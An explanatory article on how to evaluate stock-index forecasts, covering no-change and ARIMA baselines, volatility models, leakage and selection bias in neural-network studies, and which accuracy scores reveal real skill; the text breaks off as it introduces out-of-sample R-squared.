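# Evaluating forecasts of stock indices: baselines, out-of-sample testing and selection bias

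## What is being forecast, and why is "no change" so hard to beat?

Forecasting a stock index means stating, on one date, what the index or its return will be on a later date. Evaluating that forecast means comparing its errors with those of a simple alternative, on data not used to build the model. Economists have worked on forecasting stock indices for more than a century. Evaluation is easy to get wrong, largely because the simplest alternative, a forecast of no change, is very good.

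### Levels, returns and horizons

An index is a single number that tracks the combined value of a group of shares. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large American companies and weights each by its market value. Its *level* is the number itself: on Friday 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), the index closed at 7,297.07, down 108.91 points on the day. Its *return* is the proportional change over a period. If $P_t$ is the level at the close of day $t$, that Friday's simple return was

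$$\frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}} - 1 = \frac{7297.07}{7405.98} - 1 = -1.47\%,$$

and its log return was $\ln P_t - \ln P_{t-1} = -1.48\%$. For daily moves the two barely differ. Researchers often prefer log returns because they add up exactly: the five daily log returns of a week sum to the log return of the week.

The index moved a lot that week but ended only 1.27 points below the previous Friday's close, which Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) gave as 7,298.34. It rose 0.64% on Monday and 0.81% on Tuesday, the day covered by Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), and fell 1.47% on Friday.

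Shareholders also collect dividends, which the usual index level leaves out. Over the ten years to 28 November 2025 the S&P 500 returned 12.65% a year without dividends and 14.63% with them, according to *Factsheet SP 500 Nov 28 2025* (2025). The *equity premium* is the stock market's return minus that of a safe asset such as Treasury bills. If shares return 10% in a year when bills pay 4%, the premium is 6%. Anyone can earn the bill rate without a forecast, so the premium is the part worth predicting.

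The *horizon* is the time between the date of a forecast and the date it refers to. A one-step forecast covers only the next period, and the forecaster makes a new one each period using the latest data. A fixed-origin forecast covers many future periods using only the data available on a single date. Fixed-origin forecasting is much harder, and a chart of results often doesn't make clear which kind of forecast it shows.

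### Measuring the error

The no-change forecast, also called the random-walk or persistence forecast, sets the next level equal to the latest one. On the Monday, Tuesday and Friday of the week above, its errors were 46.39, 59.47 and −108.91 points. The mean absolute error averages the sizes of the misses and comes to 71.6 points. The mean squared error averages their squares, and its square root, the RMSE, is 76.5 index points. Friday accounts for half of the total under absolute error and two-thirds under squared error, because squaring gives more weight to the largest misses. Many papers also report the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, which divides each miss by the level.

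With squared error, we can calculate how much room there is for improvement. A price return of 12.65% a year is a drift of roughly 0.05% per trading day. The same factsheet gives the standard deviation of the price return as 15.12% a year, calculated from monthly values. If returns on different days are uncorrelated, dividing by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a daily standard deviation of about 0.95%. The daily drift is therefore about a twentieth of a normal daily move.

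Now suppose a forecaster knew the drift exactly. If returns have drift $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the no-change forecast has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$, and a forecast equal to the drift has $\sigma^2$. Knowing the drift therefore reduces the expected squared error by a proportion $\mu^2/(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$, which is about 0.25% here.

Drift matters more over longer horizons, because it grows in proportion to time while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. Over a year, drift is 12.65% and the standard deviation is 15.12%, so no change is a poor forecast. But that drift is an average over very different years. The S&P 500 lost 19.44% in 2022, and Silverblatt's *Market Attributes U.S. Equities* records gains of 24.23%, 23.31% and 16.39% in the next three years.

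Other indices have the same proportions. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), a paper on automated trading, reports summary statistics for several national indices from 2014 to 2024. Their mean daily returns are tiny and mostly positive, though Hong Kong's Hang Seng index averaged −0.001% a day. The returns also have fat tails, meaning that extreme days occur far more often than a bell curve implies.

### Why levels look predictable and returns do not

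*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) scored one-day-ahead forecasts of the S&P 500 on about 966 days, from September 2021 to July 2025. The no-change forecast had an RMSE of 53.16 points, a MAPE of 0.817%, and a correlation of 0.9973 with the actual closing level. On a chart, this forecast would look very accurate, because its line would be nearly identical to the actual one but a day behind.

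The correlation is high because the level moved far over four years but only a little each day. The correlation and the RMSE imply that the level had a standard deviation of roughly 700 points over the test, against a typical daily miss of about 50. Any forecast that stays near the last close therefore follows nearly all of that variation. Sitaula and Opitz also fitted five linear regressions, with inputs that included interest rates, unemployment and an index of expected volatility. All five were less accurate than the no-change forecast, with RMSEs from 54.63 to 55.19. Knowing the drift exactly would have lowered the no-change RMSE of 53.16 by about 0.07.

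When the forecast is of returns rather than the index level, there is very little left to predict. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, reported the correlation between one day's price change and the next for each of the thirty stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, over roughly 1957 to 1962. Eleven of the thirty correlations were more than twice their standard error. But with samples that long, a correlation of 0.06 is enough to meet that threshold, and it explains only 0.06², or 0.36%, of the variation in the next day's change.

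Some apparent patterns in returns may depend on outliers. *Robust estimation of the autocorrelation function via forward ratios* (2026) applied the standard estimator to daily returns of Spain's IBEX 35 from 2019 to 2025 and found a significant correlation between returns two days apart. It found no significant correlation at any lag when it used estimators designed to resist outliers.

### Why competition removes the pattern

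Suppose a public signal shows that the index will be 1% higher tomorrow. Traders who see it buy today until the price has risen by about 1%. The signal then has no forecasting value left, and tomorrow's change depends on what nobody knows yet.

The French mathematician Louis Bachelier proposed in 1900 that speculation should be a fair game. The economist Paul Samuelson gave a general proof in 1965 in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (reprinted as Samuelson, 2015), deducing from a broad model that the next price change is uncorrelated with earlier ones. He then extended the result from zero expected gain to a constant average percentage gain, which is the case that matters for shares.

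Two conditions go by similar names here. A *random walk* requires that successive changes be independent and come from the same distribution every day. A *martingale difference* requires only that the expected change be zero given what people already know. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, writes it for the excess return $r_t$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] = 0,$$

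where $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ stands for all public information up to the day before. Nothing in the equation restricts the size of the moves, or requires that one day's distribution match another's.

Shares earn a premium over bills on average, so the condition needs one adjustment for an index. Fama, in *My Life in Finance*, allows returns to differ predictably from zero, as long as their deviations from the fair reward for time and risk average zero given past information. Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets* explains that investors who dislike risk need a positive expected gain before they will hold shares. Competition does not make even this adjusted condition hold exactly, and Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, pointed out that prices in a competitive market need not be martingales.

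The *efficient-market hypothesis* is the claim that prices fully reflect available information. Fama sorted tests of it by the information they consider: past prices (weak form), all public information (semi-strong form), and private information too (strong form). If the hypothesis holds, no trading system that uses only that information has an above-normal expected return. If expected returns are also never negative, no rule for switching between a share and cash has a higher expected profit than buy-and-hold, which means owning the share throughout.

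The efficient market hypothesis is consistent with much of what people often take as evidence against it. In Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize*, the economist John Cochrane notes that an efficient market can crash, as long as nobody could have predicted the crash, and that efficiency is an ideal which real markets only approach. Fama called the hypothesis an extreme null and did not expect it to be literally true. Testing it also requires a model of normal returns, so a rejection may mean that the market is inefficient or that the model is wrong.

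Small patterns in prices can survive when trading on them costs more than it earns. The economist Sidney Alexander tested rules that buy after a rise of a set percentage and sell after an equal fall, and Fama and Marshall Blume repeated the test on the Dow stocks. Rules with triggers of around 1% beat buy-and-hold before costs, but they traded so often that a fee of about 0.1% for each purchase and sale, the least that even an exchange member paid, wiped out the advantage.

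A series can have zero correlation between its values and still be predictable. Fama gave an example in which every value is +1 or −1 and the third value is the product of the first two. Each pair of values is uncorrelated, but any two determine the third. A linear model would miss this relationship. The example is a fair reason to try nonlinear methods such as neural networks, but it is not evidence that index returns contain such a pattern.

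### The size of moves is a different matter

Fama also described a tendency for large daily changes to follow large daily changes, with a sign that looks random. This pattern is inconsistent with a random walk but not with the martingale condition. After a 4% fall, a forecaster can say with some confidence that the next day's move will be larger than usual, but has almost no idea of its direction.

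The standard tool for forecasting volatility is a GARCH model, in which tomorrow's variance is a constant plus a share of today's squared return plus a share of today's variance. The sum of the two shares measures persistence, and a value near 1 means that volatility fades slowly. If the persistence were 0.97, for example, a burst of volatility would take about 23 trading days, or roughly a month, to fade by half. Because volatility persists in this way, a paper can show that its model forecasts volatility with skill even if the model has no skill at forecasting returns.

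### Fitting, testing and the Sharpe ratio

*In-sample* data are the data that a researcher used to build or choose a model, and *out-of-sample* data are the rest. *Overfitting* happens when a model's parameters fit chance patterns in the in-sample data that do not recur. Adding $k$ useless predictors to a linear regression on $n$ days lowers the in-sample squared error by a fraction of about $k/n$ and raises the out-of-sample error by about the same fraction. With ten useless predictors and a thousand days, the apparent improvement is 1%, which is four times the gain from knowing the drift perfectly.

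A *backtest* simulates how a forecast or trading rule would have done on past data. The usual score for a trading rule is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average excess return (the return minus the safe rate) divided by its standard deviation, normally stated per year. With dividends, the S&P 500 returned 14.63% a year over the factsheet's ten years, with a standard deviation of 15.14%. If Treasury bills had paid 2% a year, buy-and-hold would have had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.83.

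### ARIMA, term by term

Between the no-change forecast and a neural network stands a family of linear models called ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average. An ARIMA($p$,$d$,$q$) model has three settings. The number $d$ is how many times the forecaster differences the series, that is, replaces each value by its change from the one before. The number $p$ is how many past values of the differenced series enter the forecast, and $q$ is how many past forecast errors enter it. With $w_t$ for the daily change in the level and $\varepsilon_t$ for the forecast error, ARIMA(1,1,1) is

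$$w_t = c + \phi\, w_{t-1} + \theta\, \varepsilon_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t.$$

If the index fell today from 7,400 to 7,300 and the model had forecast 7,410, the last change is −100 and the last error is −110. With the illustrative values $c = 3$, $\phi = -0.04$ and $\theta = 0.02$, the forecast change is 3 + 4 − 2.2 = 4.8 points, and the forecast level is 7,304.8. A normal day's move at that level is about 70 points, so the model's forecast differs only slightly from a forecast of no change.

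An ARIMA(0,1,0) model, in which $p$ and $q$ are zero, gives the no-change forecast if it has no constant and is a random walk with drift if it has one. An ARIMA model with badly chosen settings can do worse than either, which makes it an easier baseline for a new method to beat.

### Three ways an evaluation goes wrong

The first hazard is a weak baseline. A model with an RMSE of 55 points is less accurate than a no-change forecast with an RMSE of 53, but readers can't see this if a paper reports only the model's error. Sitaula and Opitz list the missing no-change forecast among the recurrent faults of papers that apply neural networks to stock prices.

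Leaked information can be much harder to spot. Nikolopoulos gives the example of scaling a model's inputs with an average taken over the whole sample, which puts information about later years into forecasts for earlier ones. Sitaula and Opitz describe a related fault, in which researchers smooth the price series and then score the model against the smoothed prices, at which nobody could have traded. This alone can cut the reported RMSE by 10 to 20 points.

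Selection can lower the reported error even when the data are sound. A researcher who trains the same network thirty times from different random starting points and reports only the best run lowers the reported RMSE by 1 to 3 points without improving the model. Trying many designs as well lowers it further. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that, after smoothing and selection, a model with a true average RMSE of about 55 points can be published with an RMSE of about 34 and no baseline for comparison.

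## Which baselines must a new model beat, and how is ARIMA made a fair one?

A new model can beat a baseline without any forecasting skill. It may use richer inputs, forecast a shorter horizon, or reflect only the tendency of shares to rise. Each standard baseline rules out a different one of these explanations, so a careful study needs several.

### What a win over each baseline shows

| Baseline | Its forecast | What a reliable win suggests about the new model |
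|---|---|---|
| No change | The next level equals the latest one | It captures something about the next move, if only the average drift |
| Historical mean | The next return equals the average past return | It separates better periods from worse ones |
| ARIMA | A linear function of past changes and past forecast errors | It uses something that a linear model of past prices misses |
| Regularised regression | A linear function of the new model's own inputs, with coefficients shrunk towards zero | Its nonlinear form adds something to its inputs |
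| Buy-and-hold (for trading rules) | None: own the index throughout | Its timing earns more than it costs |
| Exponentially weighted average (for volatility) | An average of past squared returns in which recent days count most | It captures more than the persistence of volatility |
| GARCH (for volatility) | The same, with a pull towards a long-run level | It captures more than persistence and a return to normal |
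| HAR (for volatility) | A linear function of average volatility over the last day, week and month | It captures more than persistence at those three speeds |

The no-change forecast and the historical mean differ only in the drift, which is hard to estimate. If daily returns have drift $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ past returns has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The expected squared error is therefore $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$ for the historical mean and $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$ for the no-change forecast, so the historical mean is better only when $n$ exceeds $\sigma^2/\mu^2$. That is about 360 trading days at the S&P 500's recent drift and volatility. With less history, no change is the better daily forecast even though the drift is real. For annual returns, where drift is large, the historical mean is the relevant baseline.

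A network that takes in interest rates and trading volume has an advantage over an ARIMA model, which uses only past prices. To find out whether a gain comes from the data or from the network, a researcher can give the same inputs to a linear regression. Ordinary regression overfits noisy returns, so the fair version adds a penalty. Ridge regression, for example, chooses the constant $a$ and the coefficients $\beta_j$ that minimise

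$$\sum_t \Big(r_t - a - \sum_j \beta_j x_{j,t}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2 .$$

At $\lambda = 0$, ridge regression is ordinary regression. As $\lambda$ grows, the coefficients shrink toward zero and the forecast approaches the historical mean. With one input, scaled to unit variance, and $n$ days of data, the ridge coefficient is the ordinary one multiplied by $n/(n+\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 1{,}000$ halves it when $n = 1{,}000$. The researcher has to choose $\lambda$ on training data, as with the network's settings.

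Comparing a model with buy-and-hold tests whether trading on its forecasts pays. *LSTM-ARIMA as a Hybrid Approach in Algorithmic Investment Strategies* (Kashif and Ślepaczuk, 2024) used buy-and-hold as the benchmark for trading rules on the S&P 500, the FTSE 100 and the CAC 40. The rules were based on ARIMA, on an LSTM (long short-term memory, a neural network for sequences), and on a hybrid that feeds ARIMA's errors into the LSTM. The hybrid beat the other algorithms on all three indices, but the ranking was by return relative to risk, so the result is little evidence of forecast accuracy. The paper also cites a 2021 study by Castellano Gómez and Ślepaczuk, in which an ARIMA rule did poorly against buy-and-hold over almost 31 years of S&P 500 data and did best in volatile phases.

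Buy-and-hold is harder to beat in some periods than in others. A rule that tosses a coin each day to choose between the index and Treasury bills earns half the index's average premium over bills, but its standard deviation falls only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so its Sharpe ratio is 71% of buy-and-hold's. In a falling market, the same rule halves the loss on average and so tends to beat buy-and-hold without any forecasting ability.

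Volatility forecasts have their own baselines. The exponentially weighted average sets tomorrow's variance to

$$\sigma_t^2 = \lambda \sigma_{t-1}^2 + (1-\lambda) r_{t-1}^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ is now a decay rate, commonly 0.94 for daily data. The GARCH(1,1) model, which Berger (2025), in *Deep Learning and Econometric Time Series Analysis*, uses to simulate realistic returns, is

$$\sigma_t^2 = \Omega + \alpha r_{t-1}^2 + \beta \sigma_{t-1}^2 .$$

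The weighted average is the special case of GARCH with $\Omega = 0$ and $\alpha + \beta = 1$. If a market with a normal daily volatility of 1% falls 4% in a day, GARCH with $\Omega = 0.02$, $\alpha = 0.08$ and $\beta = 0.90$ forecasts volatility of about 1.5% for the next day and about 1.2% for sixty trading days later. The weighted average forecasts about 1.4% for both, because it does not return to the normal level.

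The heterogeneous autoregressive model (HAR) forecasts realised variance, the sum of squared returns over short intervals within a day. It regresses the next day's value on the latest value and the averages over the last five and 22 days, and can be fitted by ordinary least squares. A pretrained model that forecasts volatility has to beat these simple formulas for its result to mean much.

### The random walk is an ARIMA model

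ARIMA(0,1,0) is the random walk with drift, $P_t = P_{t-1} + c + \varepsilon_t$, and gives the no-change forecast when $c = 0$. *The performance of time series forecasting based on classical and machine learning* (Uzzal and Ślepaczuk, 2023) gives the estimated drift as $(Y_n - Y_1)/(n-1)$, which depends only on the first and last values in the sample.

A larger ARIMA model contains these two as special cases, but each unnecessary coefficient adds to the error on new data. The increase is usually small. Five useless lags fitted on 1,000 days raise the expected squared error by about 0.5% and the RMSE by about 0.25%.

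Bad settings can do much more damage. ARIMA(0,2,0), which differences the level twice, forecasts that the latest change will repeat. After the S&P 500 fell 108.91 points on 4 December 2026, it would have forecast another fall of 108.91. If the index follows a random walk, the error is the difference between two independent changes, so its variance is twice that of the no-change forecast's error and its RMSE is 41% higher. Short samples are also a danger, since estimating ten useless coefficients from 60 days of data raises squared error by about 17%.

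Some ARIMA models are equivalent to a random walk. In ARIMA(1,1,1) with no constant, the autoregressive and moving-average terms cancel if $\theta = -\phi$, so the model forecasts no change. Estimates of $\phi$ and $\theta$ can then vary widely with little effect on the forecasts.

A poor choice of order might make ARIMA somewhat less accurate than a no-change forecast. If a paper's ARIMA has several times the error of that forecast, the more likely cause is how the researchers ran the test.

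### Fitting an ARIMA model fairly

Uzzal and Ślepaczuk describe the full routine for daily S&P 500 closes. They trained on the first 4,150 days, from January 2000 to June 2016, and considered the 484 combinations of $p$ and $q$ from 0 to 10 and $d$ from 0 to 3. They picked the best by information criteria, estimated it by maximum likelihood and forecast one day ahead. Their procedure then moves the training sample forward a day and repeats the steps, through 1,005 test days ending in June 2020.

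An information criterion rewards fit and charges for parameters. The two best known are

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L,$$

where $k$ is the number of estimated parameters, $n$ the number of observations and $L$ the highest likelihood the model can reach on the data. The lowest value wins. (Uzzal and Ślepaczuk use a version of AIC with a small-sample correction, which hardly matters at 4,150 days.)

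An extra lag whose correlation with the unexplained part of the next change is $\rho$ raises $\ln L$ by about $n\rho^2/2$. On 4,150 days, AIC therefore adds the lag if $\rho$ is above roughly 0.022, and BIC adds it if $\rho$ is above 0.045. On 1,000 days the thresholds rise to 0.045 and 0.083. On the shorter sample, a lag with a correlation of 0.06, the size Fama found in some Dow stocks, would be included under AIC but not under BIC. BIC will often select the random walk, and a researcher should accept that result.

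Information criteria are unsuitable for choosing $d$, the number of times an ARIMA model differences the series, because they are only valid for comparing models of the same data, and differencing changes the data. Researchers should set $d$ beforehand with a test for whether the series is stationary (whether its average and spread stay stable over time). The level of a stock index, or its logarithm, nearly always needs one difference.

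The ARIMA order must also come from the training window alone, because choosing it on the whole sample lets the test period influence the model. Uzzal and Ślepaczuk met this condition when they chose ARIMA(1,1,1). Their reported AIC and BIC differ by 25.3, as expected with four parameters and about 4,150 observations, so the selection did not use the test days.

ARIMA and its rival must also forecast over the same horizon from the same information. Berger's design for daily returns is a good example. All the models use only past returns and forecast one day ahead. Each training period lasts 1,024 days, and the test covers the next 256. For each series, Berger searches over ARMA models (ARIMA without the differencing, which calculating returns has already done) with up to five lags. The networks need rescaled inputs, and Berger rescales with the mean and standard deviation of the training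 period to keep later data out. After more than 512,000 forecasts, Berger draws the modest conclusion that recurrent networks with one layer are "a solid alternative" to ARMA.

In Uzzal and Ślepaczuk's comparison of one-day-ahead forecasts, ARIMA had an RMSE of 27.2 points and the LSTM 37.4. The LSTM was also sensitive to its settings. Training it for 300 passes through the data instead of 100 raised its RMSE to 76.6.

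### One step against many

The same paper also reports a "random walk" with an RMSE of 1,066.6 points, which ARIMA appears to beat by 97%. But a one-step random walk forecast is yesterday's close, and it can't miss by a thousand points a day on an index that averaged about 2,700. The paper describes its random walk as a simulation. Even a flat line drawn from the last training close, near 2,100, would have missed by only about 600 points on average, against the 958 reported. The finding that ARIMA beat the random walk is therefore unsound, but the finding that it beat the LSTM still holds because both models made one-step forecasts.

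A milder version of this mismatch is very common. With standard software, a researcher can forecast the whole test period from a fitted ARIMA model in a single call, which returns a fixed-origin forecast. But the usual code for a neural network slides a window of actual prices through the test period, so the network receives the latest actual close before each prediction. The charts then show the network following the index closely, while the ARIMA forecast soon becomes a nearly straight line.

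The size of the distortion is easy to work out for a random walk with daily standard deviation $\sigma$. Copying yesterday's close each day gives an error of one daily change, so its RMSE is $\sigma$. Holding the last training close throughout gives an error on day $h$ equal to the sum of $h$ daily changes, with variance $h\sigma^2$. Averaged over a test of $H$ days,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} h\sigma^2} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{H+1}{2}} .$$

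For $H = 250$, about a year, the factor is $\sqrt{125.5} = 11.2$. If $\sigma$ is 50 points, copying has an error of 50 points and the fixed line has an error of 560. Copying appears 91% better, although both forecasts use the same rule and differ only in how recent their close is. The apparent gain is 69% over 20 days and 96% over 1,005 days.

The S&P 500's upward drift widens the gap by raising a flat line's one-year RMSE from 10.7% of the starting level to about 12.9%. A single test can also give an RMSE far from these averages, because its errors share many of the same price changes. The errors on days 200 and 250 have 200 days of changes in common and a correlation of 0.89, so a year of fixed-origin forecasts contains little more than one independent result.

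Gül, Yüksel Haliloğlu, Sevgi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forecasting Performance Comparison* that researchers compare static LSTM forecasts with dynamic ARIMA and random-walk forecasts. Static forecasts use observed past values, while dynamic forecasts feed a model's own predictions back in. To test whether this mismatch explains the reputation of LSTMs, they produced static forecasts of the S&P 500 from all three models under three cross-validation schemes, which are different ways of dividing the data into training and test portions.

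Static ARIMA and the static random walk consistently matched or beat the LSTMs. With less training data, the LSTMs got worse while the traditional models held up, which is unsurprising because the no-change forecast has nothing to estimate and a small ARIMA model has only a few coefficients. The authors conclude that the reported superiority of LSTMs might come from the forecasting method "rather than a genuine predictive advantage". The study covers one index and one kind of network, so it leaves open whether another network could beat a static ARIMA.

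Networks trained on index levels tend to forecast too low, because their activation functions flatten out at high values and a rising index keeps moving into that region. In *Enhancing LSTM performance for financial time series forecasting* (Gul, Yüksel Haliloğlu and colleagues, 2026), the same group instead trained an LSTM on daily changes, as in ARIMA's differencing step, and added each predicted change to the latest observed level. This beat a standard LSTM in 56 of 60 comparisons, across five US indices, three cross-validation schemes and four error measures. The no-change forecast is the obvious next baseline, because the network would reproduce it by always predicting a change of zero.

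Mismatched forecast horizons don't explain every reported win. Singh, Sahoo and Seth (2026) found that an LSTM forecast indices of sustainable companies more accurately than a rolling-window ARIMA, which the researcher refits as the window moves forward. Such a result needs checking against the other baselines.

The reported error alone can raise doubts about a model. Pilla and Mekonen (2025), in *Forecasting S&P 500 Using LSTM Models*, favour an LSTM with an RMSE of 207 points over ARIMA. When their paper appeared in January 2025, the S&P 500 had never closed above about 6,120, so 207 points was at least 3.4% of the index, more than three times a normal daily move. Unless the forecasts reached well beyond a day, copying the last close would have been far more accurate.

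### The 2018 study that reported an 84 to 87% gain

The best-known claim for LSTMs over ARIMA comes from Siami Namin and Siami Namin (2018), in *Forecasting Economic and Financial Time Series*. They compared the two models on stock indices, most of them monthly, and on six monthly economic series, training on the first 70% of each series and testing on the rest. They reported that the LSTMs reduced error by an average of 87% on the stock indices and 84% on the economic series. A fixed-origin ARIMA would produce gaps this large, so it is natural to suspect that they used one.

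Their published algorithm doesn't support it. At each step the code fits ARIMA(5,1,0) to all the data so far, forecasts the next value, and then adds the actual value to the history. The researchers call this a "multi-step" forecast, but the code makes one-step forecasts with re-estimation. ARIMA even had an advantage, since the researchers refitted it every month and trained the LSTM only once. They fixed the order at five lags without using an information criterion, but with several hundred months of data that raises squared error by about 1%.

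ARIMA's RMSE of 55.3 points on the S&P 500 fits this reading. The paper dates the stock data from January 1985 to August 2018, but it lists 811 monthly observations for the S&P 500, which is more than 67 years. If the series ended in July 2017, as the economic series did, it began in January 1950 and the 243 test months began in May 1997. During those months the index ranged from roughly 700 to 2,500. With a monthly standard deviation of about 4.4%, a one-step no-change forecast should have an RMSE of 55 at an index level of about 1,260.

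The LSTM's RMSE of 7.8 points is implausible. It is about 0.6% of the index level for a forecast made a month ahead, which is smaller than an ordinary one-day move. The LSTM's squared error is 98% lower than ARIMA's, whereas knowing the drift exactly would reduce the error by a few per cent at most at that horizon. The network had four memory units and made a single pass through the training data, and up to 100 passes brought no consistent improvement.

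The printed LSTM code may explain the result. It feeds the network the test observation for a given month and then scores the output against that same observation, which would be look-ahead. The authors say they left out parts of the code, including the data transformation, so the printed version may be a simplification. The result could also occur if the LSTM's error was measured on a different scale from ARIMA's. Either fault is much more likely than a network that predicts nearly every monthly move in the stock market.

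The 84% error reduction for the economic series depends mostly on the money supply, because it is calculated from each model's mean RMSE across series in different units, and the money supply contributes 30.2 of ARIMA's total of 36.0. The LSTM reduced the error by 1% for medical prices and 17% for food prices, and the plain average of the six reductions is 47%. Later papers have repeated the headline figure, though Berger points out that the datasets were small and that the authors trained the network for one pass.

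### Checking a reported baseline without the data

A reader can often check a baseline's error using only the index's volatility. For India's Nifty 50, which neural-network papers often study, NSE Indices' *Index Dashboard* (2025) gives a volatility of 13.84% in the year to January 2025, and its *Nifty50 An Investment Called India* (2025) gives 13.59% in the year to June 2025. Dividing the June figure by $\sqrt{252}$ gives a daily standard deviation of about 0.86%. If daily returns followed a bell curve, the average absolute move would be 80% of the standard deviation, or about 0.69%, but fat tails lower that share. In Uzzal and Ślepaczuk's test, which included the crash of March 2020, ARIMA's mean absolute error was only 62% of its RMSE.

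A one-day no-change forecast of the Nifty over those months should therefore have a MAPE of about 0.7% or a little less. If a paper covering the same period reports a MAPE of 1.5% for its no-change or ARIMA baseline, that baseline is not a properly run one-day forecast. A no-change forecast has an error of about 1.5% when it is made five trading days ahead. A model with a one-day MAPE of 1% could beat the paper's baseline and still be less accurate than a forecast that repeats yesterday's close.

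The same check works on a model's own score. Uzzal and Ślepaczuk's survey of earlier work lists a 2019 LSTM for the Nifty 50 with a MAPE of 10.75. The index's volatility since 1999 has been 21.94% a year, which implies a MAPE of no more than about 1.1% for one-day no-change forecasts. If the 10.75 is a percentage and the LSTM was forecasting one day ahead, its error was about ten times that of repeating the last close.

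## Which accuracy scores reveal skill, and which reward any model?

A MAPE for the Nifty means little until the reader knows that repeating the last close gives about 0.7%. Every accuracy score has a reference value of this kind, which is what a forecaster with no skill would get. For one-day-ahead forecasts of the S&P 500, the reference values are roughly these:

| Score | Result with no skill | What would indicate skill |
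|---|---|---|
| RMSE of levels | About 1% of the index level | A lower RMSE than no change on the same days |
| MAPE of levels | About 0.8% | A lower MAPE than no change on the same days |
| Correlation of levels | Above 0.99 in a test of a few years | Nothing |
| Error ratio to no change | 1, or more if the forecast adds noise | A ratio below 1 |
| Out-of-sample R-squared | 0 or slightly negative | A positive value against the stronger baseline |
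| Directional accuracy | The share of up days, about 54% | A higher share than always forecasting a rise |
| Information coefficient | About 0, but far above 0 in some designs | A value above what random data give in the same design |

### Errors in points and in per cent

For forecasts $\hat P_t$ of the level $P_t$ on $n$ test days,

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (P_t-\hat P_t)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_t \left|\frac{P_t-\hat P_t}{P_t}\right| .$$

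The RMSE of a no-change forecast grows with the index. At a daily volatility of 0.95%, it is 43 points when the index is at 4,500 and 69 points when it is at 7,300. One model can therefore have a lower RMSE than another just because it was tested on earlier years, when the index was lower. MAPE corrects for the index level but not for volatility, so a calm test period lowers it for every model.

MAPE does not work for forecasts of returns. A forecast of zero has a MAPE of exactly 100% in any market, because its error each day equals the whole return. If the index moves 0.01% and the forecast was 0.05%, that day contributes an error of 400%, and a day with no move makes the score undefined. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) reports that papers at leading machine-learning conferences have used MAPE on series with values between −1 and 1.

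The choice between squared and absolute error can also bias a comparison. Forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error, while forecasting the median minimises expected absolute error. Hewamalage and colleagues describe researchers who score every model by absolute error but train only their own model to minimise it, while the rivals are trained to minimise squared error.

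### Why every forecast correlates with the level

If the forecasts and the actual levels have the same variance $V$ over the test, and the forecast errors have variance $D^2$, the correlation between them is

$$R = 1 - \frac{D^2}{2V} .$$

The correlation $R$ is above 0.99 whenever the typical miss is less than 14% of the standard deviation of the level. In Sitaula and Opitz's 966-day test, the level had a standard deviation of roughly 700 points, so a model could miss by about 100 points a day, nearly twice the error of a no-change forecast, and still reach 0.99. Repeating the close from three days earlier would score about 0.992. Correlation also ignores constant errors, so lowering every forecast by 500 points would leave $R$ unchanged.

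The reference value depends mostly on the length of the test. Over $T$ days, a random walk with daily variance $\sigma^2$ has an expected variance of about $T\sigma^2/6$ around its own average. Substituting this for $V$ and $\sigma^2$ for $D^2$ gives the no-change forecast a correlation of roughly $1 - 3/T$, whatever the volatility. For 966 days, this is 0.997, and the actual correlation was 0.9973. Individual paths vary considerably from this approximation, but the no-change forecast will usually score above 0.99 in tests longer than about 300 days.

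The neural networks that Sitaula and Opitz trained had average correlations from 0.9967 to 0.9972, all slightly below the no-change forecast's. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, found the same at shorter horizons, using models pretrained on large collections of time series to forecast Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures. Every model had a level correlation of at least 0.9996. For the Nasdaq-100 at 30 minutes, the models scored between 0.99969 and 0.99991, and the no-change forecast scored 0.99991.

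Ordinary R-squared, computed on price levels, has the same fault. It compares the squared errors with how much the level varies around its test-period average, so a no-change forecast would score about 0.995 in Sitaula and Opitz's test. *Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds* (2026) avoids this by dividing the model's squared errors by those of a no-change forecast, which are the squared daily price changes.

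### The error ratio

The simplest repair for any error measure is to divide it by the same measure for the no-change forecast. With $y_t$ for the actual return and $f_t$ for the forecast return, Upadhyay's version is

$$\frac{\sum_t |y_t - f_t|}{\sum_t |y_t|} .$$

A forecast of no change has a ratio of exactly 1. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that if the index is a random walk, no method can truly improve on that forecast, so any ratio below 1 is due to luck.

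Forecasts with no skill usually score above 1, because their own noise adds to their errors. If the forecast moves are unrelated to the actual ones and have $c$ times their standard deviation, the RMSE ratio is $\sqrt{1+c^2}$. The same formula holds for absolute errors if returns are normally distributed. At $c = 0.1$ the ratio is 1.005, so a model that forecasts tiny moves at random scores almost as well as a forecast of no change. In Upadhyay's tests, the forecasts of Kronos-small, a model pretrained on financial price records, varied about 1.5 times as much as the actual moves and had a ratio of 1.72, close to the 1.80 that the formula gives for random forecasts of that size.

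### Out-of-sample R-squared

Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, defined the score that economists now use for the equity premium:

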